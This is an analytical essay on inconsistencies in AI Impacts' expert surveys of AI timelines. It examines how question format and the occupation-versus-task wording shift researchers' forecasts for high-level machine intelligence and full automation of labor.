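# Incoherent answers in expert surveys on AI timelines and catastrophe risk

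## What the surveys ask and when answers are incoherent

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will match human workers and how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. Respondents answer with years and probabilities, which AI Impacts combines into headline figures. The most familiar figure, from the 2023 survey, is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of respondents in the same survey was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

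A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, so that one distribution could produce them all. Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 until then, but readers can already check whether two forecasts contradict each other, in which case they cannot both be right. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. For example, a respondent who gives every milestone a 0% chance forever is coherent but, judging by the last few years, badly wrong.

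### Who answers, and which questions they see

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four editions of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2023 edition, for which the researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues, five conferences and one journal. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 and wrote to all of them, but 1,607 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Respondents got $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to open it.

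The 2023 edition appears to be the latest with public results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, posted at the end of October 2025, lists the 2024 results as "coming soon" (Grace, 2025). A review from April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still gives the 2023 edition's date of 2047.

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023, the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) drew 1,714 usable answers and the one on full automation of labor (FAOL) drew 774. The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems. Each respondent got four of these, which left about 250 answers per task.

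AI Impacts also randomly varies the wording of questions to look for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by the wording. For every question about timing, half the respondents get the fixed-years framing, in which they see three horizons (usually 10, 20 and 50 years) and give the probability that the milestone is feasible by each. The other half get the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years until the milestone reaches each. Each respondent keeps the same framing throughout, to limit confusion. The last horizon in the HLMI question is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier edition, which the team kept so that results could be compared across editions.

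### From three answers to a headline date

Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. An invented respondent, Ana, gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. On a chart with years along the bottom and probability up the side, her answers are three points on a rising line. The full line is her cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that HLMI has arrived by each year. It starts at zero and can never fall. It climbs steeply over periods when she thinks arrival is likely. Between year 5 and year 20 it rises by 40 points, so she gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving in that period.

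Each respondent gives only three probabilities, so the survey team fits a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, which covers only future times, has a long right tail, and is set by two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. For each respondent, the team picks the two numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. For Ana, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at her three dates. The curve also gives probabilities she never stated, such as a 24% chance within ten years. Respondents do not see their curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through all three points, but the combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that can.

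The curves also allow the answers to be combined. Half the sample answered in years and half in probabilities, which can't be averaged with each other until both are converted to curves. The team then takes the mean of all respondents' curves at each year. For example, if Ana's curve is at 50% in year 20 and Ben's is at 10%, their combined curve is at 30%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the combined curve for all respondents the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

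So 2047 is not a typical respondent's answer, and people with extreme views affect it in ways that would not show up in a median of dates. When someone in the fixed-probabilities group answers "never", Grace and colleagues enter 100,000,000 years. A person who answers "never" for all three probabilities has a curve that stays close to zero for the foreseeable centuries, and if a tenth of the sample did the same, the aggregate could not rise above 90% in that time.

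### Four rules

The checks in the later cases apply four rules, and the first three rest on the same arithmetic. If B happens in every future in which A happens, then P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A).

- Probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later. Someone who gives HLMI 30% by 2040 cannot give it 20% by 2050, because an arrival before 2040 is also an arrival before 2050.
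- A part cannot be likelier than the whole. A flood in Paris next year cannot be likelier than a flood in France next year.
- Equivalent events get equal probability. "Machines can do every task" and "there is no task that machines cannot do" need the same number.
- A total equals the weighted sum of its conditional parts: P(C) = P(H) × P(C given H) + P(not H) × P(C given not H). With a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes by then and 5% if it does not, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.08 + 0.03, or 11%.

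In the last example, the overall risk must be between 5% and 20%, whatever the chance of HLMI. If a respondent gave those two conditional figures and an overall risk of 25%, the answers would be incoherent even if we had never asked how likely HLMI is.

A future in which machines can do every task is a special case of a future in which they can fold laundry, so doing every task is the narrower event and cannot be more probable. It is easy to apply the rule about parts and wholes backwards here, because "all tasks" sounds like the whole and "folding laundry" like the part. For the same reason, the narrower event's probability curve over time can never lie above the other's, so it reaches 50% in the same year or later.

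### Contradictions within a person and between groups

Within-person incoherence means that one respondent gives answers that contradict each other. In the 2023 ESPAI, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as time went on, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers before the analysis. Most of the contradictions behind the headline figures are between-group incoherence, which means that randomly assigned groups answer logically related questions and their aggregate answers contradict each other. For instance, the survey has three wordings of its question about human extinction. According to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), no respondent saw more than one, so any conflict between the wordings is between groups.

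Suppose one random half of a sample gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2040 on average, and the other half gives it a 20% chance by 2050. Because the split was random, the people asked about 2050 would have averaged roughly 30% if they had been asked about 2040 instead. If all of them would have answered the two questions coherently, their 2050 average could not be lower than that. So some people in the sample would have given contradictory answers depending on which question they were asked.

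We cannot tell from the data which members are incoherent, because each person answered only one question and there is no second answer to compare it with. A gap of ten points between averages could come from everybody being off by ten points, or from a tenth of the sample being off by a hundred. People may also be incoherent when the averages are consistent, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

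The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce, but in a survey this large, even a fairly small gap can meet this test. One of the extinction wordings had 661 respondents in 2023 and a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so the standard error of its mean is about one point. The 15% response rate affects whether the 2,778 respondents represent AI researchers in general, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because the people who took the survey were randomly assigned to those groups.

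The medians of coherent answers can look incoherent. In 2023, respondents were asked to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts reports mean answers of 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%. The medians are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. Medians can be used to check the rules about deadlines, parts and equivalent events, which only compare one number with another, but not to check whether answers add up to the right total.

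If each respondent's answers follow a rule that adds probabilities, the mean answers will too, but mean answers can break a rule that multiplies probabilities even when every respondent follows it. Suppose one respondent gives HLMI an 80% chance and catastrophe a 50% chance if HLMI comes, while another says 20% and 10%, and both rule out catastrophe otherwise. Their overall chances of catastrophe are 40% and 2%, with a mean of 21%. Multiplying the mean chance of HLMI (50%) by the mean conditional risk (30%) gives 15%, although neither respondent has made a mistake. Researchers should therefore check individual answers before treating a mismatch between a direct estimate and a product of averages as incoherence.

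### Why a check might fail

Even when a comparison uses large random groups and the right kind of average, finding that the answers are incoherent doesn't show why. Respondents may have read the two questions as being about different events. Both the HLMI and the FAOL question carry the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", yet Grace and colleagues suspect, from their experience of testing questions, that some people answered the FAOL question, which is about occupations, as if it asked when employers would replace their workers. If so, both of their answers may be sensible, and forcing them to agree would throw away information. AI Impacts tries to catch such misreadings by having test respondents think aloud as they answer, but the gap between HLMI and FAOL answers has persisted through the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions.

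Another possible explanation is that respondents have a belief but the answer format distorts how they report it. A request for a percentage may make people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, so that someone whose real guess is one in a million enters something much larger. AI Impacts discusses this possibility at length and doubts that it has much effect on ESPAI. Where it does happen, one format reports the belief better than the other, and finding out which would be more useful than averaging the two answers, since an average would include the distorted one.

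The remaining possibility is that respondents have no settled belief to report. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, because the answers depend so much on framing. The survey itself gives some support for this. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and the whole questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. People who first consider a question during the survey have to build an answer from whatever is at hand, including the question's wording. If so, no adjustment can recover their true view, because they did not have one. Adamczewski considers the point "rather philosophical" and pools the task and occupation answers anyway, arguing that readers will remember a single headline number regardless, and that most of them have so far picked the earlier date.

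## Asking for a probability by a year, or for a year at a probability

The clearest contradiction in the survey is between two forecasts for HLMI, which was defined the same way in both. In 2023, the respondents asked for years (the fixed-probabilities framing) as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by around 2040. Those asked for probabilities (the fixed-years framing) gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, or by around 2057.

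### The wording

Everyone first reads the definition of HLMI and an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Then the forms differ. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which the team reused almost unchanged in 2023, has these two versions:

- Fixed probabilities: "How many years until you expect a 10% probability of HLMI existing?", and the same for 50% and 90%. Each blank is followed by the word "years".
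- Fixed years: "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?", and the same for 20 and 40 years. Each blank is followed by a percent sign.

The questions about narrower tasks and single occupations use the same format with small differences. The fixed-probabilities group sees the probabilities written as "small chance (10%)", "even chance (50%)" and "high chance (90%)". For tasks, respondents say when the task will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

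AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes the odd 40-year horizon for HLMI to a typo. That horizon can't explain why two groups who were both asked about HLMI disagree about the next 20 years.

Someone who thinks the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 20 years also thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The two forms ask for different points on the same curve, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) calls them otherwise logically equivalent. Strictly, a machine that "exists in 20 years" must have been built by then and still exist, but respondents were told to assume no major disruption, so HLMI would be unlikely to appear and then vanish.

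### The 2023 answers

Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers, and they already conflict, so the gap doesn't come from the curves that the survey team fits to them. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. These are also the answers of the invented respondent Ana, so her curve can stand in for the group at other dates. In the fixed-years group, the median answers were 10% by 10 years, 30% by 20 years and 50% by 40 years.

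| HLMI arrives within | Fixed probabilities (Ana's curve) | Fixed years (median answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | about 80% | 50% |

Only the 20-year row compares two sets of actual answers. The other two rows depend on the shape of Ana's curve, although any smooth curve through her three points would give similar numbers.

A median of years can be compared with a median of probabilities because anyone whose 50% date is 20 years away or sooner must also give HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years, and vice versa. So the share of people who say "20 years or less" in one group should match the share who say "50% or more" in the other, give or take sampling error. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least half said 20 years or less. In the fixed-years group, at least half answered 30% or lower, so at most half could have answered 50%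 or more, and the share could reach half only if nobody answered between 30% and 50%.

We can also roughly reproduce the 34-year figure by hand. The mean answers in the fixed-years group were 18% by 10 years, 35% by 20 years and 55% by 40 years. A straight line between the last two crosses 50% at about 35 years. The same method fails for the fixed-probabilities group because a few enormous answers distort the mean. The mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 because of how the team enters "never".

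Asking respondents for a number of years instead of a percentage changed the forecast for HLMI by 17 years. That is more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. However, as Grace and colleagues point out, the more cautious group's 34 years is still a little shorter than the 37 years of the whole 2022 sample, so the forecast moved earlier whichever format one trusts.

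Answers also vary far more between respondents than between formats. Among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the 15th percentile was 4% and the 85th was 75%. The format still matters for the headline estimate because individual differences largely average out in a sample of this size, while an error that pushes everyone in the same direction does not.

### An even chance of an automated shop assistant

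The gap is easier to see with an ordinary job, such as retail salesperson. The survey asks when machines will be able to do that job better and more cheaply than a person. Adamczewski checked where one forecast, a 50% chance by 2043, fell among each group's answers. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave 50% as the probability for 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, the same forecast was at the 85th percentile, so about 85% of the people asked when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or an earlier year.

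An opinion that is exactly average in one half of the sample is thus unusually conservative in the other half. The counting argument gives a rough size for the contradiction. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least 85% of people gave at least an even chance by 2043. In the fixed-years group, the figure is between 50% and 75%. The percentiles alone don't give an exact figure, because many people answer with round numbers and an unknown share wrote exactly 50%. But a quarter of the group answered 30% or less, so the figure can't be above 75%. So at least a tenth of the sample, and perhaps a third, would have given at least an even chance by 2043 on one form but not on the other.

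The conflict is worse for later dates. The fixed-years group gave a median probability of 90% for 2073, fifty years after the survey. When the other group was asked for the year when the probability would reach 90%, even the 85th-percentile answer was well before 2073. More than a quarter of the fixed-years group was certain that the job would be automatable by 2073, but the rest had considerable doubt, which few of the people who gave years seem to have shared.

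### Four surveys, same direction

Katja Grace's team expected something like this. Before the 2016 survey, they had tried the questions on Mechanical Turk, a site where members of the public do small paid jobs. People there also gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities, so the effect isn't limited to AI researchers.

In the 2016 survey, the median answer to the 50% question was 40 years. The mistyped horizon happened to be 40 years too, and the median probability for it was 30%. Grace and colleagues also ran a regression on the 2016 answers, controlling for each respondent's region, seniority, citations and gender. People in the fixed-probabilities group gave times to HLMI that were about 29% shorter (the coefficient on the logarithm of years was −0.34, and e^−0.34 is 0.71). The evidence was weak, with a p-value of 0.044 and a standard error consistent with a reduction of anywhere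 from 1% to 49%.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a late-2019 survey that changed enough to be a better test than a simple rerun. It went to a new sample of authors from two machine-learning conferences, 289 of whom gave usable forecasts. It used a looser definition, under which machines together have to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and it gave the new sample horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, without the typo. The fixed-probabilities group still gave times that were 57% shorter. In the model that included both people's backgrounds and features of the survey, the format was the only significant predictor of the answers. Where a researcher had studied mattered a lot in a model with backgrounds alone, but no longer did in this one.

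For 2022, Grace (2022) gives an aggregate of 29 years for people asked for years and 46 years for people asked for probabilities. In 2023, both numbers fell by 12 years, to 17 and 34. The series currently ends there because no results from 2024 are public.

| Survey | Answers about HLMI | Fixed probabilities against fixed years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | regression on individual answers | 29% |
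| 2019 | 289 | regression on individual answers | 57% |
| 2022 | 461 | 29 years against 46 | 37% |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 17 years against 34 | 50% |

Two of the percentages come from regressions and two from aggregate forecasts, so I would not read a trend into them, but all four have the same sign. A reasonable summary is that asking for years instead of probabilities cuts the forecast time to HLMI by between a quarter and a bit more than a half.

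According to AI Impacts, earlier surveys used the fixed-probabilities format, and it lists median dates from them between 2035 and 2050 for a 50% chance of something like HLMI. If the gap between formats was as large then as it has been since, the fixed-years format would have produced noticeably later dates. The combined figures from 2016 onwards give both formats equal weight, so comparing them with the older results is partly a comparison of question formats.

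### Does it hold for every milestone?

AI Impacts wrote that in 2016 the fixed-years format "universally" gave later timelines for HLMI and the occupations. Readers can check this against the published medians wherever a year named by one group matches a horizon shown to the other.

| Milestone (2016) | Median answer, fixed probabilities | Median answer for the same horizon, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
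| Truck driver | 50% at 10 years | 50% |
| Truck driver | 90% at 20 years | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 90% at 20 years | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10% at 10 years | 5% |
| Surgeon | 90% at 50 years | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50% at 50 years | 10% |
| HLMI | 50% at 40 years | 30% |

"Universally" is almost right. The two groups agree exactly about truck drivers at 10 years, and everywhere else they differ in the same direction. The differences are large for surgeons and very large for AI researchers. One group gives the AI researchers' own job an even chance of being automatable within 50 years, while the other gives it a one-in-ten chance.

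The framing effect is less consistent for the narrower tasks. One reader of the 2016 data sampled ten of the 32 tasks and compared the formats at a 10-year horizon. Forecasts under fixed years were later for five tasks, including transcribing speech and writing a Top 40 song, the same for three, and earlier for two. The reader concluded that the effect was common but not consistent. This contradicts the 2017 paper, in which Grace and colleagues report framing effects in all their prediction questions.

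The reader has a point, but ten tasks from 2016 are weak evidence either way. Grace and colleagues had between 24 and 52 answers per task, so each format's median comes from roughly 12 to 26 people. Medians from samples that small vary a lot by chance, and they tend to land on round numbers such as "10 years" and "50%", which makes exact ties likely. If the format made no difference, then among seven tasks without a tie, five or more would lean toward later forecasts about 23% of the time. A split like that doesn't prove an effect, but it is also roughly what a moderate effect would produce in data this noisy.

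Respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 hit said 10 years, while those asked for the probability within 10 years said 27.5%. The difference went the other way for a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. There is no obvious reason for the question format to shift answers about two such similar tasks in opposite directions, and with only a dozen or two people per group, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

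The 2023 survey has about 125 answers per task in each format, and AI Impacts has published the data, so someone could count in an afternoon how many of the 39 tasks show the gap. I suspect most do, with smaller gaps for tasks that respondents thought were only a few years away, since shorter timelines leave less room for disagreement.

### Why the format might matter

Decision analysts faced this problem long before anyone surveyed AI researchers, because they often need a whole probability distribution from one expert. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people give distributions for uncertain quantities in both ways. In the fixed-probability method, people adjusted the value of the quantity until it matched a given probability, shown on a wheel. In the fixed-value method, they adjusted the probability for a given value. The fixed-value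 method did slightly but consistently better. People contradicted themselves less often and gave more accurate answers with it, and most preferred it.

This suggests that people find it easier to judge a probability than to find the value that would produce a given one. We can't predict from this which group will name later dates. If naming years were merely harder, we would expect the fixed-probabilities group's answers to scatter more widely on both sides of what they would otherwise have said, with roughly the same medians.

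#### Intervals that are too narrow

In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) asked some participants to produce an interval that should contain an unknown quantity with a given probability. These intervals were so narrow that the right answer fell outside them far more often than it should have. When people instead judged the probability that a ready-made interval contained the answer, the overconfidence almost disappeared.

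They tentatively suggest that people recall a small sample of similar cases and treat it as representative. Suppose somebody wondering how long a new technology takes to mature recalls four examples, which took between 10 and 30 years. The fraction that took less than 20 years is a rough but fair estimate of the fraction among all technologies. But the spread from 10 to 30 years is usually too narrow, because four cases will usually miss the extremes. This person would use the fraction to judge a probability and the spread to produce an interval.

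The fixed-probabilities question asks respondents for the two ends of an interval, a 10% date and a 90% date. If Winman and colleagues are right, the 90% date should be too early and the 10% date too late, while the 50% date should be unaffected. The 2016 answers about truck drivers fit this well, since the two question types agree at 50% and differ at 90%. The gap between 90% and 50% for surgeons at 50 years also fits.

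The HLMI answers do not fit this account. In 2023 the two groups differed by 20 percentage points in the middle, at 20 years, where the account predicts no difference. At the early end, people who wrote years reached a 10% chance after 5 years and people who wrote probabilities reached it after 10, the opposite of what the account predicts. Narrow intervals may explain part of the gap at high probabilities, but something else must be shifting the whole curve.

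#### What the question brings to mind

In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked one group of people for the chance that they would live to a certain age or beyond, and another for the chance that they would die by that age. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they didn't. In three studies with about 2,300 respondents, the "live to" wording produced life expectancies roughly seven to nine years longer than the "die by" wording.

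The researchers argue that people have no stored number for their own life expectancy and form one when asked. The wording of the question determines which thoughts come first. Someone asked about living to 85 first thinks of reasons they might be alive then, such as healthy grandparents, and this makes it harder to think of reasons they might not be.

This result does not apply directly to AI, because Payne and colleagues compared two questions that both fixed the age and asked for a probability. Both formats in the AI survey also ask about HLMI existing, and neither asks about its absence. If the result did carry over simply, asking "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 20 years?" would make respondents think of reasons for its arrival and so give a higher probability, but this format produces lower probabilities.

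To explain the observed direction, we need a further assumption about the other format. The question "How many years until you expect a 50% probability" more or less presupposes that HLMI is coming and leaves only the date open. To answer it, a respondent has to picture a route to HLMI and estimate how long each stage will take, whereas a respondent who gives a probability can think about obstacles without picturing a route. If respondents think this way, the fixed-probabilities group should give earlier dates at low, middling and high probabilities, and the 2023 medians show this pattern. I find this the most plausible of the explanations here, though nobody seems to have tested it on forecasts of technology.

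The raw answers give some indirect evidence that people asked for a number of years seem to give one even if they doubt that HLMI will ever be built. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it will ever be built should answer "never" when asked for the number of years until a 90% probability. Each "never" counts as 100,000,000 years, so a single one among the roughly 850 people in the group would add more than 100,000 years to the mean. The mean for the 90% question is 457,000 years, which corresponds to about four such answers. For the 50% question the mean is 1,310 years, so nobody can have answered "never". Yet in the fixed-years group, at least 15% of people gave HLMI a 10% chance or less within 40 years. Some of them presumably expect it later, but it would be surprising if hardly any seriously doubted that it will ever happen.

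#### The years on the page

The fixed-years group also sees three horizons that the other group doesn't, and numbers in a question can pull answers toward them. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of this effect, called anchoring, in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The survey's horizons should influence answers at least as much as the wheel did, since respondents may reasonably assume that the researchers picked them because something interesting happens in that range.

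If so, horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years should pull forecasts into that range, making a task otherwise expected in 5 years look further away and a milestone otherwise expected in 80 years look closer. The data fit this prediction for near-term tasks but strongly contradict it for distant milestones. In 2016, people who chose their own dates gave AI researchers' work a 50% chance of being automated within 50 years, which is at the edge of the range. With anchoring, the other group's probability for 50 years should have been at least 50%, but their median was 10%. The 2023 medians that Adamczewski gives for the automation of all occupations contradict the prediction in the same way. Anchoring may therefore add a little to the gap for near-term tasks, but it should shrink the gap for distant milestones, where the gap is largest.

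#### Misreading the form

Some people in the fixed-years group may simply misunderstand what they are supposed to enter. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, they may instead give the chance that it arrives in the first 10 years, between years 10 and 20, and between years 20 and 40. AI Impacts noticed answers of this kind in 2022, when some respondents gave three probabilities that fell over time or seemed designed to add up to 100%.

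Misreading would push forecasts in the right direction. If Ana made this mistake, she would enter about 24%, 26% and 30%. Read as running totals, her answers would give HLMI only about a 30% chance of coming within 40 years, when in fact she gives it about 80%. The survey team would not catch the mistake, because her numbers rise and don't add up to 100%. The team removes answers that add up to 100% only from people who have also given falling ones, and in 2023 only seven people met both conditions.

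We can't tell how many respondents like Ana remain in the data. But this mistake can't affect the 10-year answer, because there is no earlier period to leave out. The two groups already differ at 10 years, with answers of 24% and 10%, so misreading can at most widen the existing gap at later horizons.

#### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing AI surveys cannot show whether nearly everyone's answers shift a little between formats or a minority's shift a lot, because each respondent sees only one format. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people's answers from the 2016 survey with new ones in 2019, but those people got the same format both times. Giving a few hundred respondents both formats, some pages apart, would show which is true. Showing some of them the curve fitted to their own answers would identify those who had misread the form.

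Two other changes to the wording would be just as easy. One random group could be asked about 5, 10 and 20 years and another about 20, 50 and 100, to measure how much the listed years affect the answers. A further group could give the chance that HLMI will *not* exist in 20 years. If researchers base their answers on whatever the question brings to mind, as people apparently do when estimating how long they will live, that group should expect HLMI even later.

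## All tasks, all occupations, and the single tasks they include

Changing the answer format moved the 2023 forecast for HLMI by 17 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a 69-year gap, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Unlike the groups given different answer formats, these two groups read different definitions, so their dates conflict only if the definitions describe the same event or if HLMI cannot arrive without FAOL.

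### What each definition requires

In Grace and colleagues' wording, the definitions of HLMI and FAOL set the same standard, "better and more cheaply than human workers". HLMI requires machines to meet it on "every task", while FAOL requires that, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task" to that standard. Respondents are told to ignore anything at which humans have an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

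Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, because an occupation is either a set of tasks or, under the FAOL definition, one large task. Coordinating the tasks in a set is itself a task, such as deciding what a surgeon should do next when the scan and the symptoms disagree. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, so FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date.

FAOL could come without HLMI, though. Some tasks, such as choosing a present for one's own sister, belong to no occupation, and a machine could be a better surgeon overall but worse at tying knots. FAOL also requires only that machines "could be built", while the HLMI question is about when HLMI will exist. These differences all make FAOL easier to reach, so a coherent group could expect FAOL some years before HLMI, but not after it.

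Grace and colleagues write, more cautiously, that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. But the forecasts for the two are 69 years apart, which is not close, and the gap has been at least that large in every edition with public results. The 2024 results are not yet public.

| Edition | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 10% chance (HLMI / FAOL) | 50% chance (HLMI / FAOL) | Gap at 50% |
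|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 / 2036 | 2061 / 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 / 2050 | 2060 / 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 / 2037 | 2047 / 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about 35%, so FAOL stayed almost four times as far away. The smaller gap in 2023 therefore doesn't mean that the two groups were converging.

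AI Impacts has a third, cruder estimate. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gives a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because nobody knows how many research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

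### The answers before any curve-fitting

The gap is just as plain in the median answers that Adamczewski tabulates.

| 2023 question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance at the last horizon | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

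In the last row, FAOL gets ten more years than HLMI and still comes out 40 percentage points lower.

In the group that answered in years, at least half of those asked about HLMI put its 10% date within five years. The 15th percentile of the 10% dates for FAOL was 10 years, so at most 15% of those asked about FAOL put its date within five years. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so at least 35% of the sample would have given HLMI a 10% chance within five years but not FAOL. Comparing the shares who put the 50% dates within 50 years also gives a minimum of 35%.

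Too few people think full automation is impossible to explain the gap. The mean answer for the 50% date of FAOL was 784,000 years, which corresponds to only about three answers of "never" among nearly 390 people. Three such answers are far too few to move a median from 20 years to 70.

#### Does the answer format matter less for FAOL?

At the low end of the curve, the form of the question seems to matter less for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). People who gave years put a 10% chance of FAOL at 40 years, and people who gave probabilities put it at 50. For HLMI, the wait doubles from 5 years to 10. A smooth curve through the first group's FAOL answers is at about 20% after 50 years, ten points above the second group's 10%. The gap for HLMI after 20 years is twenty points.

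The optimistic respondents' answers still differ between question formats. At least 15% of those who gave years expected a 90% chance of FAOL within 35 years. Among those who gave probabilities, at most 15% put the chance of FAOL above 60%, even within 50 years.

Nobody can tell from the answers alone how much the format matters in the middle of the curve, because the longest horizon in the FAOL question is 50 years and most people expect FAOL later than that. Estimating the effect there requires the survey team's fitted curves. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 94 years fits the median answers of 0%, 2% and 10% almost perfectly, and it reaches 50% after about 158 years. That is more than twice the other group's 70 years, so on this measure the format matters at least as much for FAOL as it does for HLMI.

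The 158-year figure comes from fitted curves, and no respondent gave it as an answer. A gamma curve that passes through 1% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years reaches 50% after about 120 years. If the 20-year figure is 4% instead, the curve takes about 310 years. People mostly give round numbers in this range, yet a difference of three percentage points moves the date by almost two centuries. Half of the answers behind the 2116 date come from people who gave no estimate for the years after 2073, so the exact size of the 69-year gap is not very reliable. The raw answers also show a gap, so its existence does not depend on the curves.

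### Why occupations come out later

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but their preprint lists four differences that might. The journal version keeps two, the instruction about undisrupted science and the questions that precede FAOL, and leaves out the other two, which are possible misreadings.

#### Undisrupted science

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who fears a world war could therefore coherently give an early date for HLMI and a later one for FAOL.

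Fear of disruption could explain the gap only if respondents saw at least a 60% chance that something will seriously set back science before 2051. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the survey team's curves, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when HLMI is already above 50%. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, the chance of FAOL by 2051 is at least 50% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For the result to be only 20%, the chance of no disruption can be at most 40%. The 60% figure is rough because it comes from multiplying averages, but a more careful calculation would have to lower it a great deal for the explanation to work.

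The setback would also have to be temporary, because most respondents' curves make FAOL nearly certain by 2500, according to Adamczewski, which rules out a widespread belief in permanent collapse. The missing instruction may account for some years of the gap, but probably not for most of it. Adding the instruction to the FAOL question for a random half of respondents would show how many years it accounts for.

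#### The questions that come first

Before respondents in the FAOL group forecast all occupations, they forecast four specific ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast that too. The HLMI group doesn't forecast individual occupations first.

This could explain the whole gap. A set of tasks is fully automated only when the last task is, so the forecast depends on how hard people look for that task. Someone who reads "every task" may picture writing, driving and cooking, and give a date by which machines could do those. But a respondent who has just named the hardest job to automate they can think of, and predicted that it will take 80 years, can't coherently predict FAOL any sooner.

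The answers fit this account. Among respondents who gave years, Grace and colleagues compared the 50% dates from 2022 and 2023 after trimming the most extreme answers. The date moved about 32 years closer for the hardest occupation and about 38 for FAOL, but only 12 for HLMI. The margins of error are wide (5 to 59 years for the hardest occupation), and any two distant forecasts might move by similar amounts, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

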